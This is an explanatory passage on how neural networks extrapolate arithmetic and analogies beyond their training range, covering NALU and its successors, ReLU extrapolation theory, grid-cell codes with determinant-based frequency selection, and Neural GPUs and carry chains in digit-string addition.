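In the simplest version of this test, the network must return the number it receives. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to do this for numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. The networks differed only in their activation function, which each hidden unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The errors below are averages over 100 networks of each kind. Always answering 0 would give an error of 500.

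| Activation function | Output of a hidden unit | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | levels off at 0 and 1 | 493 |
| Tanh | levels off at −1 and 1 | 494 |
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | 0 if the sum is negative, otherwise the sum | 84 |
| None | the sum itself | below 0.0001 |

Sigmoid and tanh units saturate, meaning their output hardly changes once the input is large. The last layer of these networks adds up eight such outputs, so the size of its result is limited, and training raises that limit only as far as the examples require. A network that copied its input perfectly between −5 and 5 and answered 5 or −5 everywhere else would have a mean error of 495, almost exactly what Trask and colleagues measured.

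An agent with an LSTM for memory failed in a similar way in a small computer game. It received a number and had to reach a red square after exactly that many time steps. In training, the numbers ranged from 5 to 12. When given a larger number, the agent still arrived at step 12.

### Straight lines beyond the data

ReLU networks have no ceiling, but they have a different limitation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that their output approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. Let v be a direction, such as (1, 1) for two equal operands, and let t be the distance along it. As t grows,

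f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βᵥ · h

for every h > 0. The slope βᵥ depends on the direction and the training data, but not on t. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps. Experiments with ordinary networks gave much the same result, and the line often began close to the edge of the training data.

Linear extrapolation works for addition but not for multiplication. Suppose a network has learned both operations perfectly for numbers from −10 to 10, and beyond that range continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. The table shows the results along the ray where both operands are equal.

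| Operands | True sum | Network's sum | True product | Network's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 20, 20 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 300 |
| 100, 100 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 | 1,900 |

When both operands equal t, their sum is 2t, which rises at a constant rate. Their product is t², whose slope is 20 at t = 10 and 200 at t = 100, so a straight line extended from the training range falls too low. It underestimates squares for the same reason. It overestimates square roots, because their curve flattens while the line keeps rising. Xu and colleagues confirmed in experiments that ReLU networks extrapolate neither quadratic functions nor square roots.

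The straight line a network extrapolates can also have the wrong slope. In a second theorem, Xu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network learns a linear function, such as a sum, correctly for all inputs if it has enough examples covering every direction from the origin. Pairs of numbers from −10 to 10 cover every direction, but pairs from 1 to 2 cover only those in which neither number is more than twice the other, so a test pair such as 2 and 6 lies in a direction without examples. In their experiments, networks trained on restricted directions made much larger errors.

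The theorem also doesn't guarantee that small networks succeed. In the copying test, the ReLU networks, which had only eight units per layer, were off by about 17% of the average test value, even though the training numbers covered both directions.

Xu and colleagues suggest building the nonlinear part of a task into the network or its input encoding, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs could extrapolate a quadratic function, but a four-layer version could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is linear, since log 3 + log 4 = log 12. Trask and colleagues had already used them this way.

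### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask and colleagues designed a network layer that can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and called it the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, or NALU. For a list of inputs x, it computes

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

a = Wx

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

g = σ(Gx)

y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m

Here σ is the sigmoid function, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Training adjusts Ŵ, M̂ and G.

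The first equation pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. Tanh lies between −1 and 1 and the sigmoid between 0 and 1, so their product cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1. Near −1, 0 and 1 at least one of the two functions is almost flat, and further changes in Ŵ or M̂ hardly move the weight. For instance, raising both from 5 to 10 moves it only from 0.993 to 0.99995. The second equation adds inputs with a weight of 1, subtracts those with −1 and ignores those with 0. The third does the same with logarithms and then converts the result back, which turns addition into multiplication and subtraction into division. For the inputs 3 and 4, the results are:

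| Weights | a | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 1, −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |

The unit outputs a when the gate g is 1 and m when g is 0. If the weights and the gate reach these values, the unit works for 3,000 and 4,000 as well as for 3 and 4.

Trask and colleagues gave networks lists of 100 numbers. The correct answer combined two sums, a and b, each taken over a fixed part of the list that the network had to identify. The table shows errors on test problems in which a, b or the answer was larger than any in training. Errors are scaled so that a perfect network scores 0 and an untrained one scores 100.

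| Operation | ReLU capped at 6 | ReLU | No activation function | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a − b | 29.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 10.1 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| a ÷ b | 37.2 | 17.5 | 52.3 | 0.7 |
| a² | 47.0 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 0.0 |

The results for plain ReLU networks mostly fit the theorem. These networks added large numbers correctly, but their error for squares was 0.5 inside the training range and 12.2 outside it. The capped version also failed at addition, as expected of a unit that saturates. Trask and colleagues chose it as their main comparison because it did best inside the range.

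The NALU's mean squared error for division rose from 0.06 inside the training range to 0.29 outside it, but its scaled error, which is measured relative to an untrained network's, fell from 5.3 to 0.7. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) points out that an untrained network also makes larger errors on larger numbers, which makes the trained network look better by comparison.

The unit also helped as part of larger networks. A network in which an LSTM set the unit's weights learned to evaluate short programs with numbers below 100 and still worked with three- and four-digit numbers, unlike three recurrent networks without the unit. In the game with the red square, an agent with the adding half of the unit performed well for numbers up to 19, compared with about 13 for the ordinary agent, but never reached the square when the number was above 20. Trask and colleagues suspect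 that it still relied partly on its LSTM to represent the number.

### Success over many runs

Each training run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and only some starting weights lead to a correct solution. A low error in one run therefore doesn't show how often training succeeds. To measure this, Madsen and Johansen repeated the task with 100 inputs using many seeds and counted successes in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019). The networks trained on inputs between 1 and 2 and were tested on inputs between 2 and 6. A run succeeded if its test error was below that of a nearly perfect solution whose weights were off by 0.00001.

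The table includes results from a 2020 study in which both halves of the NALU were redesigned. Each figure is the percentage of runs, out of 100, that succeeded.

| Network | a + b | a − b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| No activation function | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| Complete NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Only the half of the NALU that the task needs | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Redesigned half | 100% | 100% | 98% |

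None of these networks learned division in any run. Madsen and Johansen do not think their figures contradict the original results, since a network can solve a task in one run and fail in most others.

Success rates are more informative than mean errors here because failures outside the training range can be enormous. If 99 runs learn addition exactly and one ends with a squared error of a million, the mean is 10,000, the same as if all 100 runs had failed with an error of 10,000. *iNALU* (Schlör, Ring and Hotho, 2020) describes a network with a squared error of 0.0006 inside the training range and about 450 billion outside it. Further training reduced the error inside the range to 0.00008 and increased the error outside it to almost 900 trillion. A success rate counts this network as one failure. It also has a known margin of uncertainty, with a 95% interval of 23% to 41% for 31 successes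 in 100 runs.

The success rate still depends on the error allowed. Schlör and colleagues generally accepted any squared error up to 0.0001, which is strict for products of large numbers and lenient for products of numbers between 0.1 and 0.2. Madsen and Johansen's threshold changes with the range. In *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) found that studies' set-ups differed too much for their results to be compared directly, and created a benchmark that tests every unit under the same conditions.

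### Faults and repairs

The NALU's multiplying half uses absolute values, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. It therefore computes −3 × 4 as 12. Small inputs are also a problem, because a weight of −1 means division, and an input of 0.001 then multiplies the result by almost 1,000. Even if the task is multiplication, a weight may be negative early in training, and values inside a network are often close to zero. The error then jumps, which makes it hard for training to settle on the right weights.

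No choice of weights lets the gate select the same operation for a pair of numbers and for their negatives. Schlör and colleagues consider a unit that must add both 2 + 2 and −2 + (−2). The gate is σ(Gx), so reversing the signs of the inputs reverses the sign of Gx. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a gate of 0.99 for the first pair becomes 0.01 for the second, and the unit adds one pair but multiplies the other. Madsen and Johansen also found that the gate often settled on addition or multiplication almost at random, regardless of which the task required.

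They abandoned the gate, so in their design the researcher has to choose the operation. Their Neural Addition Unit simply limits the weights to the interval from −1 to 1 and adds a penalty for values far from −1, 0 and 1. Their Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) avoids logarithms and computes

y = (W₁x₁ + 1 − W₁) × (W₂x₂ + 1 − W₂) × …

with weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes an input in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. For the inputs 3, −4 and 5 and the weights 1, 1 and 0, the result is 3 × (−4) × 1 = −12. The unit handles negative and small numbers, but it cannot divide.

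Schlör and colleagues kept all four operations in their version, the iNALU. Its two halves have separate weights, its gate no longer depends on the input, and an extra step restores the sign of a product. Training restarts from new random weights if the error stops improving. In their test with 100 inputs, almost all runs with separate weights learned addition, subtraction and multiplication, but none learned division correctly.

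Results still depended on the training interval. Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, lists success rates from the common benchmark, which uses only two inputs. These are some of the figures for multiplication:

| Training interval | NALU | iNALU | NMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to −1.1 | 0% | 12% | 68% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 100% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 20 | 84% | 100% | 100% |

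In Madsen and Johansen's harder task with 100 inputs, no network learned to multiply from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2. Madsen and Johansen do not explain why, but examples from such a narrow interval contain little information about the operation. When x and y are in this interval, the linear formula 1.15(x + y) − 1.3225 differs from xy by at most 0.0025, but for 6 × 6 it gives about 12.5 instead of 36. A network that can represent both the linear formula and multiplication has very little evidence for choosing between them, whereas the NMU on its own cannot represent the linear formula.

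Later designs addressed particular weaknesses. *Neural Power Units* (2020) used complex numbers, in which negative numbers have logarithms. On the common benchmark, a simplified version of its unit learned division in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the interval. *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity* (2022) continued work on the NMU and kept the test with separate intervals and success rates.

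Curry's own unit succeeded in all 900 runs, which covered four operations, nine intervals and 25 seeds. Like the NALU, it mixes an ordinary and a logarithmic calculation, but Curry fixed the weights on the inputs by hand. One version has the weights 1 and 1 and learns to add or multiply, and the other has 1 and −1 and learns to subtract or divide. The unit succeeded much less often when it also had to learn these weights.

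*Sketchpad* (2026) lists these units as one of several approaches, alongside networks that calculate with digits and models that contain an arithmetic module which training does not change. Other researchers build in different operations. Hashemi and colleagues designed a form of attention that uses addition and maximum, because many methods for finding the best route or selection need only addition and a maximum or minimum. On a set of eleven such tasks, it handled unfamiliar magnitudes better than ordinary attention.

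### What a built-in operation leaves to learn

A unit that already contains multiplication cannot show that networks discover multiplication from examples. Trask and colleagues present the NALU as an example of designing a network with a bias towards a chosen class of functions. The test then measures whether training can find the right settings, and the difficulty of this varies greatly. If each weight is −1, 0 or 1, an adding unit with 100 inputs has 3¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, while one with two inputs has nine. In Curry's unit, the only thing left to learn is whether to use the ordinary or the logarithmic calculation, so its perfect score is weak evidence about learning arithmetic.

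A network without activation functions learned addition in all 100 runs, so learning addition does not require a special unit. Marcus's objection that a unit holding a whole number is already a variable applies to this network too. Multiplication is a better test of the special units because the ordinary networks never learned it.

The NALU was designed to be able to represent multiplication almost exactly for positive numbers, but it did not learn to multiply in any of Madsen and Johansen's 100 runs, which trained it on numbers between 1 and 2. A lack of capacity cannot explain this failure, since the solution was available to the network and training did not find it.

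People can read the rule these units follow from their weights, which is an advantage over standard networks. If an adding unit's weights are both exactly 1, people can conclude that it computes x₁ + x₂ for every pair of numbers, apart from rounding, which they couldn't establish with any finite set of test problems.

Reading the weights is harder when the unit is part of a larger network. In one of Madsen and Johansen's experiments, a convolutional network converted pictures of digits into numbers, and an NMU multiplied them. Some networks found a solution that the researchers had not intended. For a picture of a 9, the convolutional part produced 81, and the NMU used a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, which gave 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. The same weight gives the correct value for any digit d if the convolutional part produces 10d − 9. Madsen and Johansen added a penalty to prevent this, but networks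 trained on sequences of two digits had similar success rates without it, even on sequences of up to 20 digits. The researchers could therefore tell the two solutions apart by the weights but not by the test scores.

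## One design for both tasks: points on a grid, shifted and scaled

The analogy and arithmetic tests described so far used different inputs, networks and scoring, so it is hard to tell whether a remedy for one would help with the other. Mondal and colleagues put both tasks into one format. Every term of a problem is a point with two whole-number coordinates, and the network chooses the last term from seven candidates, so random guessing is right 14.3% of the time. The network receives the coordinates in a code modelled on the activity of certain brain cells. With one part of this code, ordinary networks trained in a small corner of the space solved analogies and sums almost perfectly across the rest of it. If the code accounts for most of this success, the result is weaker evidence that the networks themselves can generalize.

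### Points, regions and foils

In training, all coordinates lie between 0 and 99. Analogies follow the parallelogram model, with equal steps in both coordinates. The six foils are other points in the same range that don't complete the analogy. The table shows one training problem and two test problems made from it.

| Problem | A | B | C | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (12, 30) | (20, 45) | (50, 22) | (58, 37) |
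| Translated by 300 | (312, 330) | (320, 345) | (350, 322) | (358, 337) |
| Scaled by 3 | (36, 90) | (60, 135) | (150, 66) | (174, 111) |

The step is (8, 15) in the first two rows and (24, 45) in the last. For the translation split, Mondal and colleagues added 100, 200, and so on up to 900 to every coordinate, which gives nine separate test regions along the diagonal of a space 1,000 units wide. For the scale split, they multiplied every coordinate by the same whole number, listed in the article as 1 to 9. Some of the scaled problems remain within the training region. For example, a factor of 1 changes nothing.

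The networks trained on 653,216 analogies. Another 163,304 from the same region served for validation, and each test region had 20,000 problems.

In the arithmetic task, the network adds or multiplies two points coordinate by coordinate, and an extra input marks which operation to use. A training sum might be (12, 30) + (41, 25) = (53, 55). The answer determines the test region. Both of its coordinates lie between 100 and 199 in the nearest region and between 900 and 999 in the farthest. A problem in the region from 300 to 399 could be (112, 230) + (241, 125) = (353, 355).

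The regions are defined by the answer, not the operands. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so sums beyond the nearest test region must contain operands larger than any in training. Products can fall in those regions even when all the operands are below 100, as in (18, 13) × (20, 25) = (360, 325), and 30 × 31 = 930 reaches the farthest region. The article gives no separate range for the operands, so it is unclear how often the multiplication test included new ones.

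It is also unclear where the arithmetic foils lie in the test. Mondal and colleagues describe them as points between 0 and 99 but don't say whether they shift with the answer. If they stay in that range, (353, 355) is the only candidate with large numbers. A network has no reason to learn to use size as a cue in training, where all seven candidates have the same range, but a clean test would not include that cue.

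### A code that repeats

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places in an animal's surroundings, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. Neuroscientists have since found similar responses to tones, odours and abstract dimensions, which is why Mondal and colleagues thought that such a code might also serve for analogies and arithmetic. They did not train a network to produce it but calculated the response of each artificial cell to a point A with a formula:

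x = max(0, cos z₀ + cos z₁ + cos z₂)

zᵢ = bᵢ · (F·A + offset)

The three cosines are waves that run across the plane in the directions b₀, b₁ and b₂, at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. The cell responds most strongly where all three crests coincide. F sets the frequency of the waves, and the offset shifts the whole pattern across the plane. There are nine frequencies, each twice the one before, and 100 offsets (called phases) for each, which makes 900 cells. With the published settings, the peaks are about 412 units apart at the lowest frequency and 1.6 units apart at the highest.

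A simplified code shows why repetition helps. Suppose the pattern repeats every 10 units, so that the network sees only the last digit of each number. The analogy 3:7::5:9 then looks exactly like 403:407::405:409, and 13 + 14 = 27 looks like 113 + 214 = 327. More generally, let φ(n) be the position of the number n within a wave of frequency f, measured in cycles and ignoring whole ones. Since φ(n) is just fn without its whole part,

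φ(A + B) = φ(A) + φ(B)

up to a whole cycle. An analogy likewise stays true when positions within the cycle replace the numbers, because equal steps move the wave forward by equal amounts. If the training region covers the full cycle, the network has already met every such position. A point near 900 then gives it nothing new, and what is extrapolation in the coordinates becomes interpolation in the code. The same happened when Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the sine and cosine of its input.

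This works only for patterns that fit inside the training region. For the cells with the lowest frequency, 100 units cover about a quarter of the distance between peaks, so at 350 these cells respond in combinations that never occurred in training. A network that learned to rely on them will answer incorrectly there, even though the input also includes cells that would have led it to the right answer.

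### Choosing the frequency by a determinant

Mondal and colleagues address this by using only the training data to choose the frequency whose cells vary most and overlap least. They based their method on determinantal point processes, probability distributions that physicists first used for particles that are rarely found close together. In such a process, the probability of selecting a subset of items is proportional to the determinant of a matrix that records how the items vary and how similar they are, so subsets of similar items are unlikely.

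For two cells with variances v₁ and v₂, the determinant is v₁v₂ − c², where c is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. If the cells are independent and each has a variance of 2, the determinant is 4. If their covariance rises to 1.9, so that they are nearly copies of each other, the determinant falls to 4 − 3.61 = 0.39. Two independent cells that hardly respond to changes, with variances of 0.5, have a determinant of only 0.25. With more cells, the determinant measures the volume that their responses span, which is large only if the cells vary a lot and in different ways.

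Finding the best subset exactly would take far too long for hundreds of cells. Mondal and colleagues therefore gave each cell an adjustable gate and looked for the gates g that maximise

Σ log det( diag(σ(g_f)) (V_f − I) + I )

where the sum runs over the nine frequencies f. V_f is the 100-by-100 matrix of variances and covariances at one frequency, calculated over the training region. I is the identity matrix, and the sigmoid function σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. If all gates are 1, the expression in brackets is simply V_f. A gate of 0 turns its cell's row into a row of the identity matrix, which removes the cell from the determinant. For values in between, the determinant equals the average one would get by including each cell at random with a probability equal to its gate.

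Once the gates have settled, the method selects the frequency with the largest log-determinant, and the LSTM or transformer trains on only that frequency's 100 cells out of 900. In their replies to reviewers, Mondal and colleagues explain that the gates are not used after this step and that the selected frequency was always one of the three highest, whose peaks are 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 units apart. These patterns repeat many times within the training region, so their cells' responses vary widely, whereas at the lowest frequency some cells hardly respond and others respond alike.

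They call the procedure DPP attention, but it differs from attention in a transformer, which computes new weights for the items in each problem. DPP attention selects cells once, before the network is given any problems, and uses neither the right answers nor the test regions. The most interesting part of the method is that it still finds the cells that carry over. However, it doesn't take into account whether a task needs the cells it discards. For instance, the positions of two numbers within a short cycle aren't enough to judge which number is larger, just as the last digits alone don't show whether 403 is larger than 7.

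### Results

The LSTM scored each candidate in turn, as in the test by Webb and colleagues. With the selected frequency, it solved analogies and sums almost perfectly in all nine test regions, both translated and scaled. On products it averaged about 65%, while every alternative stayed below 20%.

The alternatives used the same grid code in different ways. One gave the LSTM all 900 cells and did worst on translated analogies. Silencing a random half of the cells during training helped somewhat, as did a penalty on large gates, but both remained far behind. Temporal context normalization also did badly, but Mondal and colleagues applied it to the output of a trained encoder that read the whole grid code. It would have cancelled any translation or scaling exactly if applied to the plain coordinates, so its low score doesn't show that it is unsuited to these analogies.

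Replacing the LSTM with a transformer changed little. Given the full code, the transformer did poorly on analogies and scored about 20–30% on arithmetic. With the selected frequency, it was again nearly perfect on analogies and addition, and multiplication improved by roughly 40%. The transformer's own attention had access to the same useful cells among the 900 but did not learn to rely on them, because the coarse cells are just as informative on the training data.

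To separate the contribution of the code from that of the selection, Mondal and colleagues varied each of them:

| Code | Selection by determinant | Translated analogies | Scaled analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | one frequency | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| Grid | gates on all cells, trained together with the task | 30–60% | 20–40% |
| Grid | none | nearly 25% above the other codes | above the other codes |
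| One-hot or smoothed one-hot | none | about 15% | mostly above guessing |

In a smoothed one-hot code, each point also activates the units for neighbouring points, much like place cells, neurons that fire at one location. With the determinant objective added, the smoothed code did nearly 30% better than the plain one-hot code, but still much worse than the grid code. Memory limits restricted that comparison to two test regions. Neither half of the method is enough on its own. The result for gates on all cells suggests that it matters to remove the other frequencies completely rather than just turn them down.

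None of the networks received the coordinates as two plain numbers. Networks without activation functions learned addition from plain numbers in all 100 of Madsen and Johansen's runs, and a four-term analogy is just as linear. The low scores of the LSTM and the transformer therefore apply only to one-hot and full grid codes, and these networks might still be able to extend a sum or an analogy under a different code.

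Each condition involved only three trained networks. That is enough for analogies and addition, where two kinds of network scored close to perfect across many regions. The 65% average for multiplication is less reliable, because it could come from three networks with similar scores or from one that scored 95% and two that scored 50%, and these results would need different explanations.

### Why multiplication lagged behind

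To find an explanation, Mondal and colleagues compared the distribution of each selected cell's responses in training with its distribution in the test regions. The average distance between the distributions was 0.0002 for addition and 0.001 for multiplication, on a scale where 0 means the same direction. They concluded that the code preserves the structure of multiplication less well than that of addition. The evidence is thin, because both distances are tiny and measure each term separately, not the relation between the terms.

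The equation for φ suggests a more direct reason. For whole numbers A and B,

φ(AB) = B · φ(A)

again up to a whole cycle. A small error in reading φ(A) shifts a sum by the same small amount, but it shifts a product B times as far. If B is 30, an error of a hundredth of a cycle grows to almost a third of a cycle. The network also needs B itself, not just its position in the cycle, and a single frequency does not supply that reliably. Addition is a smooth rule on the cycle that holds everywhere, while multiplication looks nearly irregular.

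Mondal and colleagues accept that their network falls short of a real procedure for multiplying. They suggest the network might be enough for the kind of rough estimates young children make before they learn multiplication at school.

### What the candidates conceal

A code that makes distant regions look alike makes them impossible to tell apart. At the highest frequency, moving 7 units right and 4 up shifts the three waves by nearly whole numbers of cycles (5.02, 4.99 and −0.03), so they end up almost where they started. At this frequency, the right answer in the example above, (58, 37), has nearly the same code as (65, 41), and no cell's response differs between the two points by more than about a tenth of its maximum. At the next two frequencies, the points that nearly match (58, 37) are (72, 45) and (86, 53), respectively.

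Random foils seldom fall on such points. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two points whose waves agree to within 5% of a cycle in two of the directions, which largely determines the remaining one. Roughly 1% of all points would then look the same to it as the right answer, or about 100 of the 10,000 in a test region. But six random foils would include one of these points in only about 6% of problems, and the network would get half of those right by guessing. It would score about 97% even though it could not narrow the answer to fewer than about 100 points.

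Mondal and colleagues drew their foils at random. A harder test would place them at points the code cannot distinguish from the correct answer. Hill and colleagues did something similar when they chose wrong answers that each completed a different relation.

They also ran a version without candidates, in which the network had to produce the code of the answer. With the selected frequency, the average squared error in the test regions was close to zero for analogies and addition. For multiplication it was 0.11, compared with about 0.17 for a network that trained on all frequencies. This shows that the network doesn't succeed merely by eliminating implausible candidates. But the ambiguity remains, because the network produces only the 100 responses at the selected frequency, and these fit many points in every region, much as the same last digit fits many different sums.

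Adding more frequencies from this code would not fully solve the problem. Each pattern has exactly half the spacing of the one before, so a shift that returns the coarsest pattern to its starting point also returns all the finer ones to theirs. A network that uses only patterns that fit inside the training region therefore still cannot distinguish between regions.

Cycles whose lengths have no common factor avoid this. Cycles of 3 and 6 steps together repeat after 6 steps, but cycles of 3 and 4 repeat only after 12. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, build a memory from such cycles, which they identify with the groups of grid cells in the brain. Cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps distinguish 2,310 positions with only 28 units. The part of their system that learns never receives the positions. It receives only what the memory holds from the last time the cycles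 were at a given position, so it cannot tie its rule to particular positions.

He and Wu also derive how such a system should fail. If the cycles together repeat after L steps, then on longer inputs it starts to confuse moments that lie a multiple of L apart. When it reverses a string of n random bits, the first L answers are right and the others are right half the time, which gives an accuracy of

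(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With L = 60 and n = 100, that is 80%. The measured accuracy followed the predicted curve. Installing larger cycles after training moved the limit without any new learning, and a system trained on strings of at most five symbols then reversed a string of a million. This task reveals the confusion as soon as it begins, which a choice among random candidates does not. It also separates the rule, which the system learned, from the range over which the rule holds, which its designers supplied.

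### Codes with addition built in

*High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* (2025) uses the additive property of periodic codes directly. It describes an operation that combines the codes of two positions into approximately the code of their sum, if the cells' offsets meet certain conditions. In the simplest case, each block of cells is a ring with one active cell. If cell 3 is active in one five-cell ring and cell 4 in another, the operation activates cell 2 in the resulting ring, because 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 more than a full turn. Each block does this independently, whatever the size of the numbers.

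*A Grid Cell-Inspired Structured Vector Algebra for Cognitive Maps* (2025) defines a similar operation for points on a plane and demonstrates it on a simple analogy. Combining two codes corresponds to adding two steps, so the operation suits the parallelogram formula.

In both cases the designers specified the operation themselves. Mondal and colleagues' LSTM and transformer had to learn from examples how the codes of the terms relate, which makes their experiment a better test of learning. But the operation shows that there was little to prevent the networks from generalizing to new regions, because once the code is periodic and the coarse cells are removed, addition is the same rule on the same small set of inputs in every region.

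### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published the reviews with the authors' replies. Its final assessment was that the work is important and the evidence that the method improves generalization is compelling. A reviewer of the original version, *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Codes Supports Out of Distribution Generalization*, had been more doubtful about how general the method is. The reviewer noted that whole numbers are easy to place on a grid, but that the terms of other analogies would first have to be mapped into a space where equal relations are equal steps, which might be most of the work of solving them.

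Mondal and colleagues agreed that they had tested only such linear spaces. For family trees, rings and other structures, they suggested using grid cells to encode the structure itself, or deriving a code from predictions about which states tend to follow which. The second kind of code may have no separate frequencies to choose from, in which case the selection procedure would need to change. They also acknowledged that their work does not address how a brain or network would find out which code suits a task.

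The reviews also called the analogies simple. Mondal and colleagues conceded this, but replied that the LSTM and the transformer had failed on them without the selection step. The only earlier model they knew of for this form of analogy had the reasoning programmed in, whereas theirs learned it.

Whether a brain could carry out the selection is also an open question. Mondal and colleagues pointed to a 2022 neural network algorithm that maximises a determinant in a biologically plausible way. They also predicted that if an animal or a person repeatedly performs a task in one small part of a space, high-frequency grid cells should increase their activity more than low-frequency ones.

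The reviewer called the comparisons "a bit of a straw man", because an LSTM or transformer whose training included shifted problems might learn to adjust to shifts without any special procedure. This objection received no direct answer. An experimenter could check it by training on shifts of 100 to 400, for example, and testing on shifts of 500 to 900. Success would mean that variety in the training data can replace the selection step, though it requires a wider training range.

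## Arithmetic on digit strings: numbers longer than any in training

When a network reads numbers as strings of digits, a number longer than any in training is new only in its length. For example, 47,586 is written with the same ten digits as 586. But to add numbers in this form, the network must repeat a procedure at every place, matching the digits that belong together, adding them and carrying. Many networks that do this perfectly at the lengths in their training data fail when the numbers are one digit longer.

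### What a longer sum demands

Suppose a network has trained on sums of numbers with up to three digits, and the test problem is 47,586 + 52,417 = 100,003.

| Place | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6, 7 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 8, 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5, 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 7, 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 4, 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
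| Hundred-thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In longer sums, the digits to be added are further apart than in training. The two units digits are four symbols apart in 586+417 and six apart in 47586+52417. In the second sum, the carry from the units has to pass through four places, whereas in a three-digit sum it can pass through two at most. The network must also write six digits before stopping, although no answer in training had more than four.

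An experimenter can test these demands separately. For a network trained on shorter numbers, 41,325 + 32,451 has operands of a new length but requires no carries. For a network trained on random five-digit sums, 44,445 + 55,555 has a familiar length but an unusually long carry chain. A digit can also be new in its position. If every training number has three digits and begins with a digit above 5, then 212 + 130 puts 2 and 1 in the hundreds place, where neither appeared in training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* that training on such numbers makes a network fail on shorter ones too.

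The length of the answer matters separately from the length of the operands. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) further trained BART, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on sums whose operands and answer all had three digits. It solved every new sum of that kind. It solved 15 of 1,500 sums when at least one operand had two digits, and none of 1,500 when the operands had three digits but the answer had four, as in 500 + 600.

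Random tests at the trained length reveal none of these failures. The operands are no longer than before, and with enough examples every digit has occurred in every position. Long carry chains are possible but rare, since the digits in four given places all add up to 9 in only about one random sum in 10,000. Random tests with longer numbers expose problems with length and position but still not with carrying, because a carry passes through seven consecutive places where the digits add up to 9 in only about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000.

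### The Neural GPU and its carry chains

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, designed a network for problems of any length. The Neural GPU holds the whole problem in a grid of numbers and repeatedly applies the same small convolutional layers to it. The number of repetitions equals the length of the input, so a longer sum gets more steps. The network also uses the same weights at every position, like the convolutional network that Mitchell and Bowers trained to copy digits.

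Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, written with the units digit first. They compared it with an LSTM with attention and a recurrent network with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The table shows how many additions each got entirely right.

| Binary digits per number | Neural GPU | Network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
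| 20 (in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also multiplied 2,000-digit binary numbers without error, while the LSTM did not learn multiplication even at 20 digits. These are the best results from 729 runs with different settings and seeds. Usually only a few of those runs worked at 2,000 digits, though many more did at 200.

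A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that networks with over 99% accuracy on random numbers much longer than those in training typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 binary places. Random sums rarely contain such carries, because a carry continues for k places with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20. After problems with long carries were added to the training data, the networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in them could be longer than that.

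Price and colleagues also trained a network for decimal addition with 1,121 different seeds and measured the carry length at which half its answers were wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the seeds and at least 33 for another 5.5%, and the best network reached 112. A few runs therefore came much closer to the real procedure than the rest. Testing on random sums would hardly have shown this difference. Multiplication had similar gaps. A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly could solve 2 × 2 but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2.

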